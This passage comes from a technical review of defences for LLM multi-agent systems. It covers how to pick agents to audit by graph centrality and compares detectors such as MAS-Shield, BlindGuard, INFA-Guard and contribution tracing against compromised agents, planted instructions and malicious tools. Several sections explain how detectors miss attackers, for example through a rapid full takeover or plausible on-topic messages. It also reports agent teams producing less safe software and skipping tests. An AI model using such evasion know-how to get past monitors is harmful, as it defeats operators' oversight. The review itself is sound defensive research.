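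Those results reflect the whole system, including the sentries and the panel. To isolate the effect of choosing agents by centrality, Wang and colleagues also ran one version of MAS-Shield that audited randomly chosen agents and another that audited all agents. The table gives percentage accuracy on the common-sense questions.

| Graph | No attack | Attack, no audit | Random agents | Central agents | All agents |
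|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 91.46 | 67.86 | 87.74 | 90.64 | 91.03 |
| Cycle | 88.91 | 65.44 | 87.22 | 87.55 | 87.35 |
| Complete | 90.93 | 68.79 | 90.07 | 90.13 | 90.41 |
| Star | 91.75 | 68.73 | 85.67 | 90.78 | 91.12 |
| Tree | 90.68 | 65.27 | 86.38 | 89.31 | 90.15 |

Choosing central agents helped most in the star, where it beat random choice by 5.1 points. The advantage was 2.9 points in both the chain and the tree. In the cycle and the complete graph, the two methods scored nearly the same, as expected, since all agents in these graphs are equally central. Auditing every agent in the cycle scored slightly lower than auditing a selection, which suggests that differences of a few tenths of a point are mostly noise.

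Averaged over the five graphs, auditing random agents raised accuracy by 20.2 points, compared with 22.5 for auditing central agents and 22.8 for auditing all agents. Most of the benefit therefore came from auditing some agents, whichever they were. Tracing errors upstream probably helped, since it lets even an audit of a badly placed agent find the source of an error that has spread.

The position of the compromised agent also matters, but the paper does not report separate results for central and peripheral attackers. A centrality score selects an attacker at the centre of the star first, whereas with an attacker at the edge, MAS-Shield normally has to wait until the error reaches the centre. A fair test of selection by centrality would report both cases, given how much more damage a compromised hub did in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*.

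Wang and colleagues also tested systems of 10, 20 and 40 agents, with up to 30 per cent of them compromised. With at most 10 per cent compromised, accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack. They did not repeat the comparison with random auditing at these sizes, so the evidence for choosing agents by centrality comes from graphs of six agents.

### Why these graphs cannot separate the measures

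MAS-Shield always uses the sum of degree, betweenness and closeness, so its results cannot show whether any one of them alone would have done as well. *Centrality-Based Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems* (2026) tests the three separately. Doing the same on MAS-Shield's five graphs would have revealed little, because the graphs are too small and too regular for the measures to pick different agents.

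Thirty per cent of six agents is one or two, depending on rounding. In the cycle and the complete graph, all agents tie on degree, betweenness and closeness. In the star, the centre comes first on all three measures. In the chain, the two middle agents have the highest betweenness and closeness, and no agent has a higher degree than they do. A tree of six agents can take only six shapes, including the star and the chain. If links run both ways, each of these shapes has an agent that ranks first or ties for first on all three measures, and a pair that could be the top two on all three, depending on how ties are broken.

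None of the five graphs has dense teams joined by few links. With six agents, that structure would not be enough to make the centrality measures pick different agents. For example, if a single link joins two fully linked teams of three, the two agents it connects have the highest degree, betweenness and closeness. The measures can disagree in larger systems, such as the nineteen-agent hierarchy in the worked example.

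Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for auditing only the top 25 to 30 per cent of agents. They call a message path effectively audited if it includes at least one selected agent. They assume a power-law degree distribution, in which a few agents, the hubs, have very many links and most have few. Most paths in such a graph run through the hubs, and the chance that a random path avoids all of them falls exponentially with the path's length.

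The exponential fall does not require hubs, though. If an operator selects 30 per cent of the agents at random in a large graph, a path through five agents has about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) of avoiding all the selected agents. Hubs should make the fall steeper, but a system with teams of similar size may have no hubs, and the five test graphs are too small to have a meaningful power law.

The argument fails in the eighteen-agent example, where choosing agents by degree gives worse coverage than choosing them at random. Thirty per cent of eighteen is 5.4, so the operator would audit five agents. The five with the highest summed score lie on 131 of the 153 shortest paths between pairs of agents, or 86 per cent. The five with the highest degree lie on only 97, or 63 per cent, because they are all on one team: gateway A and four of its teammates. Five agents chosen at random would lie on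 71 per cent of the paths on average.

### The summed score in the eighteen-agent graph

The summed score did well in that comparison because it includes betweenness. The table splits the score into its parts, using the standard form of closeness. The last column uses a different normalisation, which rescales each measure from 0 for the lowest agent to 1 for the highest before summing.

| Position | Degree part | Betweenness part | Closeness part | Sum | Sum after stretching |
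|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay R | 0.176 | 0.699 | 0.548 | 1.42 | 2.00 |
| Gateway A | 0.412 | 0.485 | 0.486 | 1.38 | 2.41 |
| Gateways B and C | 0.294 | 0.382 | 0.436 | 1.11 | 1.54 |
| Other A agents | 0.353 | 0 | 0.370 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Other B and C agents | 0.235 | 0 | 0.327 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

R has the lowest degree of all the agents but still comes first. The sum mostly follows betweenness, which has a standard deviation of 0.21 here, compared with about 0.06 each for degree and closeness. A measure that varies more between agents has more effect on the ranking. Normalisation only gives the three measures the same maximum, so it doesn't balance their contributions, contrary to what Wang and colleagues say.

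When removing up to four agents, MAS-Shield selects the same ones as betweenness, which is the best choice for one or two agents but not for three or four. Degree and closeness affect only the fifth pick, when the ordinary team members tie on betweenness and those in the largest team, A, score higher on the other two measures. Removing R, the gateways and an agent from team A reduces the mean spread to 4.4, compared with 4.7 if the fifth agent comes from team B or C. The best five to remove are the gateways and two other agents from team A, which would reduce it to 3.8. Removing the five agents with the highest degree would reduce it only to 9.6.

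The nineteen-agent hierarchy gives little support for adding several centrality measures together to guard against choosing the wrong one. The orchestrator's summed score is 1.42 and each lead's is 1.27, so the sum again selects the same agents as betweenness, although degree worked better with a budget of two or three agents.

The way the measures are normalised can also change which agent is chosen first. After stretching, gateway A overtakes R in the eighteen-agent graph, so an operator who could remove only one agent would make the worse choice. The paper's formula is ambiguous about normalisation. As printed, it multiplies closeness by $n-1$ and then divides it by $n-1$, which changes nothing. If closeness in that formula is the plain inverse of the total distance, closeness adds almost nothing to the score and gateway A leads R by 0.93 to 0.91. All three versions choose the same agents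 when two to four are selected.

### Scoring again after each choice

MAS-Shield scores all agents once and takes the top of the list, so it can select agents that do the same job, such as R and the gateways. Wang and colleagues dropped the summed score in a later system, BRA-Audit, which selects one output at a time and recalculates the value of the remaining outputs after each choice.

Each output's weight is the number of rounds since its agent's last audit, multiplied by the number of outputs an error in it could affect, including itself. This weight counts again in every later output that depends on it, until an audit removes it. BRA-Audit picks the audit point that removes the most weight from later outputs. In a pipeline of five outputs whose agents were all last audited one round ago, the weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Auditing the second output removes 5 + 4 = 9 from each of three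 later outputs, for a gain of 27. Auditing the middle one removes 12 from each of two, for a gain of 24. The first audit therefore goes to the second output, whereas betweenness and closeness are highest at the middle of a two-way chain.

When it audited 40 per cent of the candidates, BRA-Audit scored 0.860 on reasoning questions and 0.902 on a research task, compared with 0.820 and 0.821 for random audit points. On the coordination tasks of AgentsNet, removing the count of affected outputs lowered the score from 0.821 to 0.793. Removing the time since the last audit lowered it further, to 0.758, so the time since the last audit contributed more than an output's place in the graph. The published comparisons do not include MAS-Shield's summed score, so it is unclear how much BRA-Audit gained by abandoning it.

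*Beyond Passive Aggregation* (2026) applies a similar idea to devices that jointly train a model without a central server. Its method ranks the devices using degree and a local version of betweenness, then works down the ranking and accepts only devices with neighbours that no earlier choice covers. In graphs without hubs, it relies on coverage alone. In the eighteen-agent graph, such a rule would stop an operator from choosing gateway A and then its teammates, because they add no new neighbours.

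Itkin (2026), in *How Much Does Correctness Cost?*, studies where to put a few strong models that correct weaker ones. In the model, each agent holds a belief, expressed as a number, and moves it towards the average of its neighbours' beliefs. A common anchor of strength $\kappa$ steadies all agents, and a corrector of strength $w$ pulls one agent towards the truth. The value of placing a corrector at agent $i$ is

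$$\Delta_i = \frac{w \, \lVert M^{-1} e_i \rVert^2}{1 + w \, e_i^{\top} M^{-1} e_i}, \qquad M = L + \kappa I$$

where $L$ is the matrix with the agents' degrees on the diagonal minus the adjacency matrix, $I$ is the identity matrix and $e_i$ is a vector with a 1 for agent $i$ and 0 elsewhere. After each placement, $M$ changes and the method calculates all values again. For correctors of equal cost, Itkin proves that this achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible reduction in the model's measure of error. On a random graph, it also beat placement by degree and random placement.

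Itkin describes the highest-scoring agents as "amplifiers and bridges", but whether bridges score highest depends on the anchor. In the eighteen-agent graph with $w$ = 1, the relay R ranks first when $\kappa$ = 0.01. When $\kappa$ = 1, it ranks last and the ordinary members of the two small teams rank first. A strong anchor stops errors before they travel far, so correcting a bridge has little effect, and the remaining errors are most concentrated inside the small teams.

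## Choosing agents by conduct, role or permissions instead

Instead of using centrality, an operator can choose agents by what they write, how much they contributed to a decision, their role or their permissions. All of these methods need information that the communication graph lacks, and some of it exists only once the agents are running.

### Flagging agents by what they write

Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, look for agents whose messages are unlike the rest. Their system turns each agent's message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It combines this with the average vector of the agent's neighbours and the average of the whole system. A small neural network turns the combination into one vector $z_i$, and the agent's anomaly score is

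$$s_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{sim}(z_i, z_j)$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and sim measures how alike two vectors are, with 1 for vectors that point the same way. The agents with the highest scores lose their outgoing links.

BlindGuard needs the text of every agent's messages and some attack-free conversations to train on. It needs no examples of attacks, because during training it adds random noise to some agents' vectors and learns to distinguish those agents from the others. G-Safeguard, an earlier detector, learns from conversations in which the compromised agents are labeled.

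Miao and colleagues compromised three agents in chains, trees, stars and random graphs. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. BlindGuard lowered the attack success rate after three rounds in all 24 combinations of graph and attack. For example, when the attackers planted instructions to give wrong answers to common-sense questions in a star, BlindGuard cut the rate from 50.3 to 22.0 per cent, and G-Safeguard cut it to 19.3 per cent. On kinds of attack that neither system had trained on, BlindGuard ranked a compromised agent as more suspicious than a normal one 73 to 79 per cent of the time, against 60 to 64 per cent for G-Safeguard.

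These tests favoured BlindGuard somewhat, because it always flagged three agents and there were always three to find. With a version that flagged every agent above a fixed score, 27.0 per cent of the attacks in the star succeeded, compared with 22.0 per cent.

In one case, a compromised agent at the edge of a star network sent a wrong answer to the central agent. BlindGuard missed the attacker and flagged the central agent, which was benign. Cutting the central agent's outgoing links still stopped the wrong answer from spreading, because the agents at the edge had no links to each other. Any of the usual centrality measures would have selected the same agent without using the content of the messages.

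The false alarm did little harm because the agents decide by majority vote and can still reach a decision without one of them. In attack-free tests, BlindGuard lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points. If the central agent were an orchestrator that assigns the work, cutting its outgoing links could halt the system.

Communities could cause more false alarms, because BlindGuard compares each agent with the whole system. In the eighteen-agent example, vectors might have a similarity of 1 within a team and 0.2 between teams, with the relay R at 0.2 to everyone else. A healthy agent in team A would then have an average similarity of 0.51, one in team B or C would have 0.42, and R would have 0.24. A compromised member of team A whose similarity to its teammates drops to 0.8 would still average 0.44, so it would look less suspicious than R and all ten agents in the small teams. Training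 BlindGuard on normal conversations from the same system might teach it to ignore differences between teams, but Miao and colleagues did not test graphs built from communities. They found that BlindGuard sometimes flags healthy agents for reasoning in an unusual format, and misses compromised agents that stay on topic and add plausible caveats.

*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates attackers from infected agents, which start out healthy and later adopt an attacker's claims. Infected agents keep spreading those claims after the attacker has gone. Attack success was higher when the defence dealt only with attackers than when it dealt with both groups, by 11 per cent for attacks that used false memories and 30 per cent for attacks that used malicious tools.

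INFA-Guard estimates the chance that an agent is an attacker and the chance that it is infected. It bases both estimates on the agent's latest message, the change since its previous message and the average of its messages over all rounds. Because an infection must come from a neighbour, if an agent looks infected but has no suspicious neighbours, INFA-Guard either treats the agent as uninfected or treats a neighbour as suspicious. It then replaces attackers with copies of a healthy agent and has a language model correct the replies of infected agents, so the links between agents stay in place.

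In random graphs of GPT-4o-mini agents, INFA-Guard cut the success rate of tool attacks from 67.5 to 2.1 per cent, while the next best defence cut it to 12.0 per cent. The advantage was smaller for planted instructions on common-sense questions, where attacks succeeded 23.3 per cent of the time with INFA-Guard and 26.9 per cent with the next best defence. Without retraining, INFA-Guard also cut attack success from 20.9 to 9.1 per cent in systems of 20 agents and from 17.3 to 9.2 per cent in systems of 50. Unlike BlindGuard, it needs labelled training examples. It also has to observe at least one round of dialogue before it can act.

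Communities make the neighbour rule less informative. If an ordinary member of team A in the eighteen-agent example becomes infected, the source could be any of its six teammates. They are all neighbours of each other, so the rule identifies the team but hardly narrows the search within it. An infection in R narrows the search more because it must have come from one of the three gateways.

### Tracing a decision back to its sources

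*Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much each agent contributed to the final decision. As in BRA-Audit, each agent has a separate node for every round. A language model outside the team reads each message and the recipient's next output, then gives the link a value $g_{ij}$ of 1 if the recipient adopted the message, 0 if the message made little difference and −1 if the recipient contradicted it.

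In the last round, an agent scores 1 if its answer matches the team's final decision and −1 if it does not. The method then works backwards:

$$\text{Score}(i) = \frac{1}{k_i} \sum_j g_{ij} \, \text{Score}(j)$$

where $k_i$ is the number of nodes that node $i$ sends messages to. An agent's total is its average over all rounds. The method flags agents whose total differs from the other agents' totals by at least 1.5 on average, and removes their messages.

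Wu and colleagues compare this to PageRank, but dividing by $k_i$ means that an agent gains nothing from having many recipients. If everyone accepts every message and agrees with the final decision, all agents score 1 whatever the graph, so scores differ only when agents disagree.

Suppose one agent in a team of five argues for a wrong answer over two rounds, and the others reject it. The attacker scores −1 in both rounds and the others score 1. The difference of 2 is enough to flag the attacker. If the others all switch to the wrong answer in the second round, the attacker scores 1 in both rounds, while the others score −1 and then 1, for an average of 0. The difference is only 1, so a quick and complete takeover escapes detection. With four rounds, the difference reaches 1.5 if the others don't switch until the last round.

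Wu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4o with a flat team of five agents and a hierarchy of five respondents and two evaluators. The table compares it with G-Safeguard, which they say needs retraining for new graph structures. Each cell gives the result for the flat team first and the hierarchy second. Detection is an average over five kinds of attack, and accuracy also includes runs without an attack. In the tests with changing graphs, the links and the agents under attack varied over time.

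| Result | Contribution tracing | G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, fixed graph | 92%, 93% | 87%, 88% |
| Detection, changing graph | 92%, 94% | 84%, 83% |
| Accuracy, fixed graph | 88%, 86% | 85%, 83% |
| Accuracy, changing graph | 88%, 85% | 83%, 81% |

Contribution tracing did about as well on changing graphs as on fixed ones, while G-Safeguard got worse. But most of contribution tracing's success came from local disagreement. A version that used only link values, without working backwards, still detected 86 and 85 per cent of attackers on fixed graphs.

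*Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2026), the paper's ICML version, describes finding the corrupted agent after the discussion ends. That is soon enough to remove that agent's messages and correct an answer, but too late to stop a payment an agent has already sent.

Community size can also determine whether the method finds an attacker. Suppose an attacker in the eighteen-agent example misleads its whole team early in a long discussion, while the other agents keep the right answer and outvote them. An attacker in team B then differs from the other agents by about 26/17 = 1.53 on average, just enough for the method to flag it. An attacker in team A differs by only about 22/17 = 1.29, because more agents share its low score, so the method misses it. Wu and colleagues' two designs are too small to show this effect.

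### NetSafe's comparison of graph metrics

A better measure might still let the operator predict from the graph where an attack will do the most harm. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed such a measure and compared it with two standard metrics. They had six GPT-4o-mini agents answer questions over ten rounds while one of them defended wrong answers. The agents were connected in a chain, a cycle, a binary tree, a star or a complete graph. False claims did the most damage in the star, where accuracy on simple facts fell from 95.0 to 66.8 per cent.

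The new metric, attack path vulnerability (APV), is the share of shortest paths on which the attacker sends a message onward. Yu and colleagues compared it with two standard metrics, the attacker's eigenvector centrality and network efficiency, which averages the inverse distances between all pairs of agents. They ranked the five graphs by each metric and by the normal agents' accuracy in the last round. They report an average Kendall correlation of 0.367 for APV, 0.067 for network efficiency and −0.567 for eigenvector centrality. They conclude from this that APV is the most consistent of the three, and that only practical experiments can evaluate safety effectively.

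The published scores instead make eigenvector centrality the best match on facts and common sense if every metric is counted in the same direction. A good measure of danger should be high where accuracy is low, so its correlation with accuracy should be negative. Yu and colleagues reversed the sign for APV but not for the other two. The table counts them all in the same direction and adds the measures that NetSafe did not test. A value of 1 means that a higher score always went with lower accuracy.

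| Metric | Facts | Common sense | Mathematics | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector centrality | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.57 |
| APV | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Betweenness | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Closeness | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.23 |
| Degree | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.13 |
| Network efficiency | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.07 |

The paper reports 0.10 for APV on common sense, but its scores and accuracies give 0.5. APV and betweenness have identical results because they rank the five graphs in the same order. The two measures are closely related, since APV counts the paths through the attacker, as betweenness does, and adds those that start there.

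With only five graphs, the gap between 0.57 and 0.50 means little. The mathematics results are weak evidence too, since final accuracy there varied only from 83.0 to 85.8 per cent. The comparison also ranks several graphs by how much damage an attacker in a given position does, whereas an operator has one graph and must choose agents within it.

A smaller NetSafe experiment comes closer by moving the attacker within the same graph. On common-sense questions, final accuracy in the star was 53.5 per cent with the attacker at the centre and 55.5 per cent at the edge. In the chain, moving the attacker from the end to the second position, which is more central, raised accuracy from 65.4 to 67.5 per cent. In the tree, moving it from the root to a child with more links raised accuracy from 57.5 to 58.0 per cent. The more central attacker did slightly less harm in two of the three graphs, though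 the differences are small enough to be noise.

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* found a much larger effect of position in a star than NetSafe did. One likely reason is that NetSafe's star has extra links. Its published efficiency and eigenvector scores are consistent with a central agent whose five neighbours also form a ring, so an attacker at the edge would talk directly to three agents instead of one. None of NetSafe's graphs has communities, so the results don't show whether APV would help in a modular system.

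### Putting one agent in charge of safety

An operator can also choose an agent and give it a special role. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided up the work, the coders had no direct links to each other, and no agent was malicious. The researchers asked whether a team would treat safety as seriously as a single agent with the same task.

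In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, but it was impossible to do both. Teams generally chose a less safe compromise than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. Agents in teams were also less likely to test the finished program or fix problems they found.

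The most effective simple change was to name one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to edit any file. On average across the models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points, slightly more than the 24 points gained from using a single agent. Adding a safety specification written by the manager raised the gain to 32 points. The effect of the lead alone varied widely, from a gain of 79 points with Mythos Preview to a loss of 0.6 points with Opus 4.1.

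The second task was a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. A safety lead alone improved the safety score by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The lead and the specification together improved it by 8.5 points, less than the 12.4 points for a single agent. The combination is therefore better supported than the lead alone.

Centrality could not have picked the lead, because every measure ranks the manager first in this graph and ties the eight coders. Neither making the manager responsible for safety concerns nor having it review the work closed the gap on the sepsis task. But this comparison between a central and a peripheral agent is confounded, because the lead could edit every file, while the manager had no editing tools and dealt only with the concerns that coders raised.

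An operator needs to know each agent's job and what it can change to appoint a lead, but does not need to calculate centrality. Communities could still matter, because a lead in one team may be unable to see or repair another team's work. Srinivasan and colleagues avoided that problem by giving all nine agents a shared workspace. The workspace also let a coder's files reach the other coders without a message, so a graph of direct messages would understate how far an error could spread.

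### Limiting what agents can do

Permissions are a more direct guide to how much damage an agent can do. Under least privilege, a long-standing rule in computer security, each program gets only the access its job requires. A research agent might be allowed to read web pages but not send email. Operators can also require a person's approval for sensitive actions, such as making payments or deleting data. Coding agents commonly ask for the user's approval before running certain commands.

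An orchestrator needs limits on what it can delegate as well as on its own tools. The manager in *Aligning AI Teams* had no file-editing tools, but it could still change files indirectly by assigning the work to a coder. Requiring approval for any sensitive change a coder makes, whoever requested it, closes that route.

The main argument for centrality is that an operator can calculate it before anything goes wrong. An operator can also check permissions in advance. In magelab, the software Srinivasan and colleagues built for their experiments, one settings file lists each agent's role, tools and connections before the run starts, so an operator can use it both to rank agents by centrality and to find those with dangerous tools.

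Ranking agents by permissions can give a completely different order from ranking them by centrality. Suppose that an ordinary member of team B in the eighteen-agent example is the only agent that can make payments. No centrality measure would put it near the top. If each misled agent does the operator one unit of harm, an error that reaches all eighteen does 18 units. If a single bad payment can do 100 units, the payment agent should come first even if its errors never spread. Dividing the graph into different communities would not change this, because the agent's permissions don't depend on them.

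The graph still shows how a false instruction could reach the payment agent. An instruction from an ordinary member of team A would have to pass through gateway A, R and gateway B, so a check on any of these could stop it. An attacker inside team B could reach the payment agent directly. Watching the bridge agents therefore protects the payment agent from other teams but not from agents in its own team, so payments still need a limit or an approval step.

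Some checks on conduct add so little time or computation that an operator can run them on every agent. BlindGuard increased the average time for three rounds from 0.53 to 0.56 minutes, and INFA-Guard increased input tokens by 7.2 per cent and output tokens by 9.3 per cent. Where such checks are good enough, an operator has less need to choose a few agents by centrality. Centrality remains useful for placing checks that take much more time or computation, such as review by a person or a much stronger model, and for systems whose messages the operator cannot read. It is most useful when agents have similar permissions, because they then differ mainly in how far their errors can spread.

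## How far centrality measures agree across real networks

The small graphs in the earlier sections show that centrality measures can select different agents, but not how often they do. To find out, network scientists have computed several measures on many real networks and correlated the rankings. According to *Bringing Order to Network Centrality Measures* (2026), nearly all other comparisons are meant to find the measure that works best for one particular task. The correlation studies cover networks of people, animals, proteins, routers or power stations, so they offer only indirect evidence about what to expect from a network of AI agents.

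### Agreement over all nodes

Oldham, Fulcher and colleagues (2019), in *Consistency and differences between centrality measures across distinct classes of networks*, computed 17 measures on 212 networks. For each pair of measures, they averaged Spearman's $\rho$ over the networks, and 97 per cent of these averages were above 0.5. When they used link weights, in the 39 networks that had them, 80 per cent of the averages were above 0.5.

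The averages hide large differences between networks. Oldham and colleagues found that the single pattern that best summarises all the scores in a network explained 93 per cent of the variation in some networks and only 45 per cent in others. They also mention earlier work in which closeness and eigenvector centrality correlated at 0.91 among collaborating physicists and at −0.04 in a power grid. An operator therefore can't assume that two measures which agree on one graph will agree on another.

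Bi, Jiao and Zhou (2025), in *Performances and Correlations of Centrality Measures in Complex Networks*, found less agreement when they compared 16 measures on 80 networks of 110 to 6,288 nodes. Kendall's $\tau$ averaged about 0.55 over all pairs of measures, and more than 38 per cent of the pairs were below 0.5, compared with 3 per cent in the study by Oldham and colleagues. Bi and colleagues attributed this to the newer measures they included. The choice of statistic probably matters too, because $\tau$ is usually lower than $\rho$ on the same data. For normally distributed scores, a $\rho$ of 0.5 corresponds to a $\tau$ of about 0.35.

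In this study, degree belongs to a group of seven measures that all correlate above 0.7 with each other. Closeness and eigenvector centrality belong to a group of four that correlate above 0.8. Correlations between the two groups are mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. Betweenness is in neither group and is one of five measures that correlate only weakly with the rest. Of the standard measures in the study, which did not include PageRank, betweenness is therefore most likely to give an operator a different ranking.

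### Agreement on the top few

*The Multiple Instances of Node Centrality and their Implications on the Vulnerability* (Nomikos, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2013) compares the highest-ranking nodes under seven centrality measures in internet providers' router networks. The table compares degree with betweenness in four of these networks. The overlap column shows the paper's figures converted to the Jaccard index.

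| Network (dataset and provider number) | Spearman's $\rho$, all nodes | Share of top 5% in common | Overlap | Nodes with only one link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIDA, 1557 | 0.95 | 53% | 0.36 | 54% |
| Rocketfuel, 1239 | 0.96 | 85% | 0.74 | 82% |
| Mrinfo Tier-1, 1239 | 0.86 | 54% | 0.37 | 43% |
| Mrinfo Transit, 3292 | 0.94 | 40% | 0.25 | 32% |

Three of the networks have almost the same correlation, but their overlaps range from 0.25 to 0.74. Nomikos and colleagues trace the high correlations mainly to routers with a single link. Such a router has the lowest possible degree, and its betweenness is zero because no path between other routers passes through it. Both measures therefore rank all these routers at the bottom, which raises the correlation whether or not the two measures agree on the highest-ranked ones. The same would happen in a deployment where many workers exchange messages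 only with their lead.

Only two pairs of measures were strongly correlated and shared more than 80 per cent of their top nodes: degree and PageRank, and closeness and harmonic centrality, a variant of closeness that averages inverse distances. The other pairs rarely shared much more than 60 per cent. Nomikos and colleagues found higher agreement in a set of smaller research networks with known link capacities, where they compared the top 15 per cent of nodes. Degree and betweenness shared 78 per cent of those nodes, and betweenness and eigenvector centrality shared 67 per cent. Larger selections overlap more by chance, since two random selections of 15 per cent of nodes would share 15 per cent of their members on average, compared with 5 per cent for selections of 5 per cent.

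Nomikos and colleagues also removed each measure's top nodes from each network. The network broke up in similar ways when two measures had similar top nodes, but often broke up differently when they had similar full rankings.

If only one agent can be monitored or restricted, the choice of measure matters only when the measures disagree on the top node. Bloch and colleagues tested this on random networks with an average of two links per node. Degree and closeness correlated at 0.83 and had the same top node in 78 per cent of simulations.

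Bi and colleagues compared where the top nodes lie under different centrality measures. In one network of 3,665 nodes, the top 37 by subgraph centrality, which counts walks that return to their starting node, were all in one region. The top 37 by leverage centrality, which compares a node's degree with its neighbours' degrees, were spread over the whole network. Across all 80 networks, the five measures with the most widely spaced top nodes were the same five that correlated weakly with the others, including betweenness.

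Bi and colleagues expect two measures to share top nodes when each measure's top nodes are tightly clustered, because many real networks have a single dense core where both clusters would lie. A system of several equally dense teams has no such core, so each measure's top nodes could cluster in a different team.

### Why some graphs force agreement

Schoch, Valente and Brandes argue in *Correlations among Centrality Indices and a Class of Uniquely Ranked Graphs* (2017) that agreement between centrality measures depends on the graph, and that on some graphs the measures cannot disagree. A high correlation between two measures therefore doesn't necessarily mean that their formulas are alike.

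Their argument starts with pairs of nodes. Node $v$ dominates node $u$ if each of $u$'s neighbours is either $v$ itself or a neighbour of $v$. Any contact that $u$ has, $v$ has too, so a reasonable measure should not rank $u$ higher. *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), an encyclopedia of centrality measures, writes the rule as

$$N(u) \subseteq N(v) \cup \{v\} \;\Rightarrow\; c(u) \le c(v)$$

where $N(u)$ is the set of $u$'s neighbours and $c$ is the centrality score. Closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality all obey it, according to CRAN's *Neighborhood-inclusion in networks*, a guide to software for such comparisons. So do degree and, when all links run both ways, PageRank, as their formulas show.

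In a threshold graph, one node of every pair dominates the other. You can build such a graph by adding nodes one at a time and linking each new node either to all existing nodes or to none. A star is a threshold graph because the workers can be added first, without links, and the orchestrator last, with links to them all. Every measure that satisfies the rule ranks the nodes of a threshold graph in the same order, except that one measure may have ties where another has none.

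Modular graphs are very different. In the system of ten fully linked teams of ten, one lead per team holds the links to the other leads. Domination settles the order, or a tie, for all 450 pairs of agents in the same team, but for none of the 4,500 pairs from different teams, because agents in different teams have too few neighbours in common for one to dominate the other. The measures can therefore disagree on 91 per cent of the pairs. An operator has to make these comparisons when deciding which teams deserve the most attention.

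*Zoo of Centralities* describes a way to rank nodes without choosing a measure. The method takes every complete ranking that respects the domination rule and gives each node its average position, called its expected rank. In the eighteen-agent example, expected rank would put the three gateways first and the relay R fourth. R's average position is near the middle because R neither dominates any agent nor is dominated by one, so it is little indication of R's importance as a bridge. The calculation is too slow for large networks unless the operator samples the possible rankings.

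Schoch and colleagues expect centrality measures to disagree more the further a graph is from a threshold graph. They measure this distance with the majorization gap. The online tutorial *Advanced Centrality Concepts*, by schochastics, describes the gap as the number of links one would have to rewire to get a threshold graph.

Oldham and colleagues compared how well the majorization gap and other properties of their 212 networks predicted the average correlation between centrality measures. When they ignored link weights, modularity was the only significant predictor, and more modular networks had lower correlations. The gap was not significant, even when they left modularity out. The result was less clear in the 39 weighted networks, where a model with the gap explained 55 per cent of the variation between networks and one with modularity explained 49 per cent.

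They also made 100 copies of each network, rearranging the links at random but keeping every node's degree the same. The majorization gap depends only on the degrees, so each copy had the same gap as its original. The measures still often agreed more closely on the copies, so the arrangement of links in the originals must have lowered agreement. Networks that were more modular than their copies also tended to have weaker correlations between measures than the copies did.

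These results weaken the case for the gap as a predictor more than they weaken the argument about domination. Whether one node dominates another depends on which neighbours they share, and a list of degrees doesn't show that. Oldham and colleagues add that a large gap allows measures to disagree more but doesn't guarantee that they will. They also caution that a network's modularity depends on the algorithm that divides it into communities.

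### How communities pull the rankings apart

Communities make betweenness and degree diverge because a node can bridge communities with few links, as the relay R does in the eighteen-agent example. Nomikos and colleagues note that degree can overrate nodes in isolated groups and underrate the bridges between groups. In their router networks, however, well-connected routers were often also on the shortest paths, which helped keep the two rankings similar.

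Eigenvector centrality concentrates in the densest community, as it did in team A of that example, because it ranks nodes by how many very long walks start from them, where a walk may revisit nodes. The number of walks grows tenfold with every step in a team where everyone has ten links, and ninefold where everyone has nine. After twenty steps, an agent in the first team has about eight times as many walks as an agent in the second, and the ratio keeps rising until walks that cross between the teams limit it. If a single link joins a fully linked team of eleven to a fully linked team of ten, the average score in the larger team is ten times that in the smaller one.

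This also explains a result that Bi and colleagues found surprising, the correlation of 0.97 between eigenvector centrality and subgraph centrality. They give a formula for the subgraph centrality of node $i$ that uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_l$ of the adjacency matrix:

$$C_i = \sum_l (v_l^i)^2 e^{\lambda_l}$$

where $v_l^i$ is the entry for node $i$ in the eigenvector that belongs to $\lambda_l$. If the largest eigenvalue is far above the second, its term outweighs the others and the ranking follows eigenvector centrality. Two teams of similar density have similar eigenvalues, so both contribute to the sum. For the teams of eleven and ten, the average subgraph score in the larger team is only about 2.5 times as high. In less regular teams, a well-connected agent in the weaker team could then outrank ordinary members of the stronger team on subgraph centrality but not on eigenvector centrality.

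The measures disagree in this way on some nodes in real networks. When Oldham and colleagues grouped nodes by their scores on all measures, several networks had a group with high closeness and eigenvector centrality but low betweenness. These nodes were in a central cluster and had well-connected neighbours, but lacked links to the rest of the network. Choosing by eigenvector centrality would therefore favour nodes that choosing by betweenness would pass over. The measures largely agreed on other nodes, and nearly all networks had some that scored high on most measures and some that scored low on most.

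### Standard and community-aware measures

In *Characterizing the interactions between classical and community-aware centrality measures in complex networks*, Rajeh, Savonnet and colleagues (2021) compared ten standard measures with 28 community-aware ones. Some of the community-aware measures use only links inside communities (one counts a node's links to its own community), others use only links between communities, and a third group combines the two.

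The researchers first used artificial networks of 2,500 nodes with an average of eight links per node and varied the mixing parameter $\mu$. The table gives the most common range of Kendall's $\tau$ between standard and community-aware measures.

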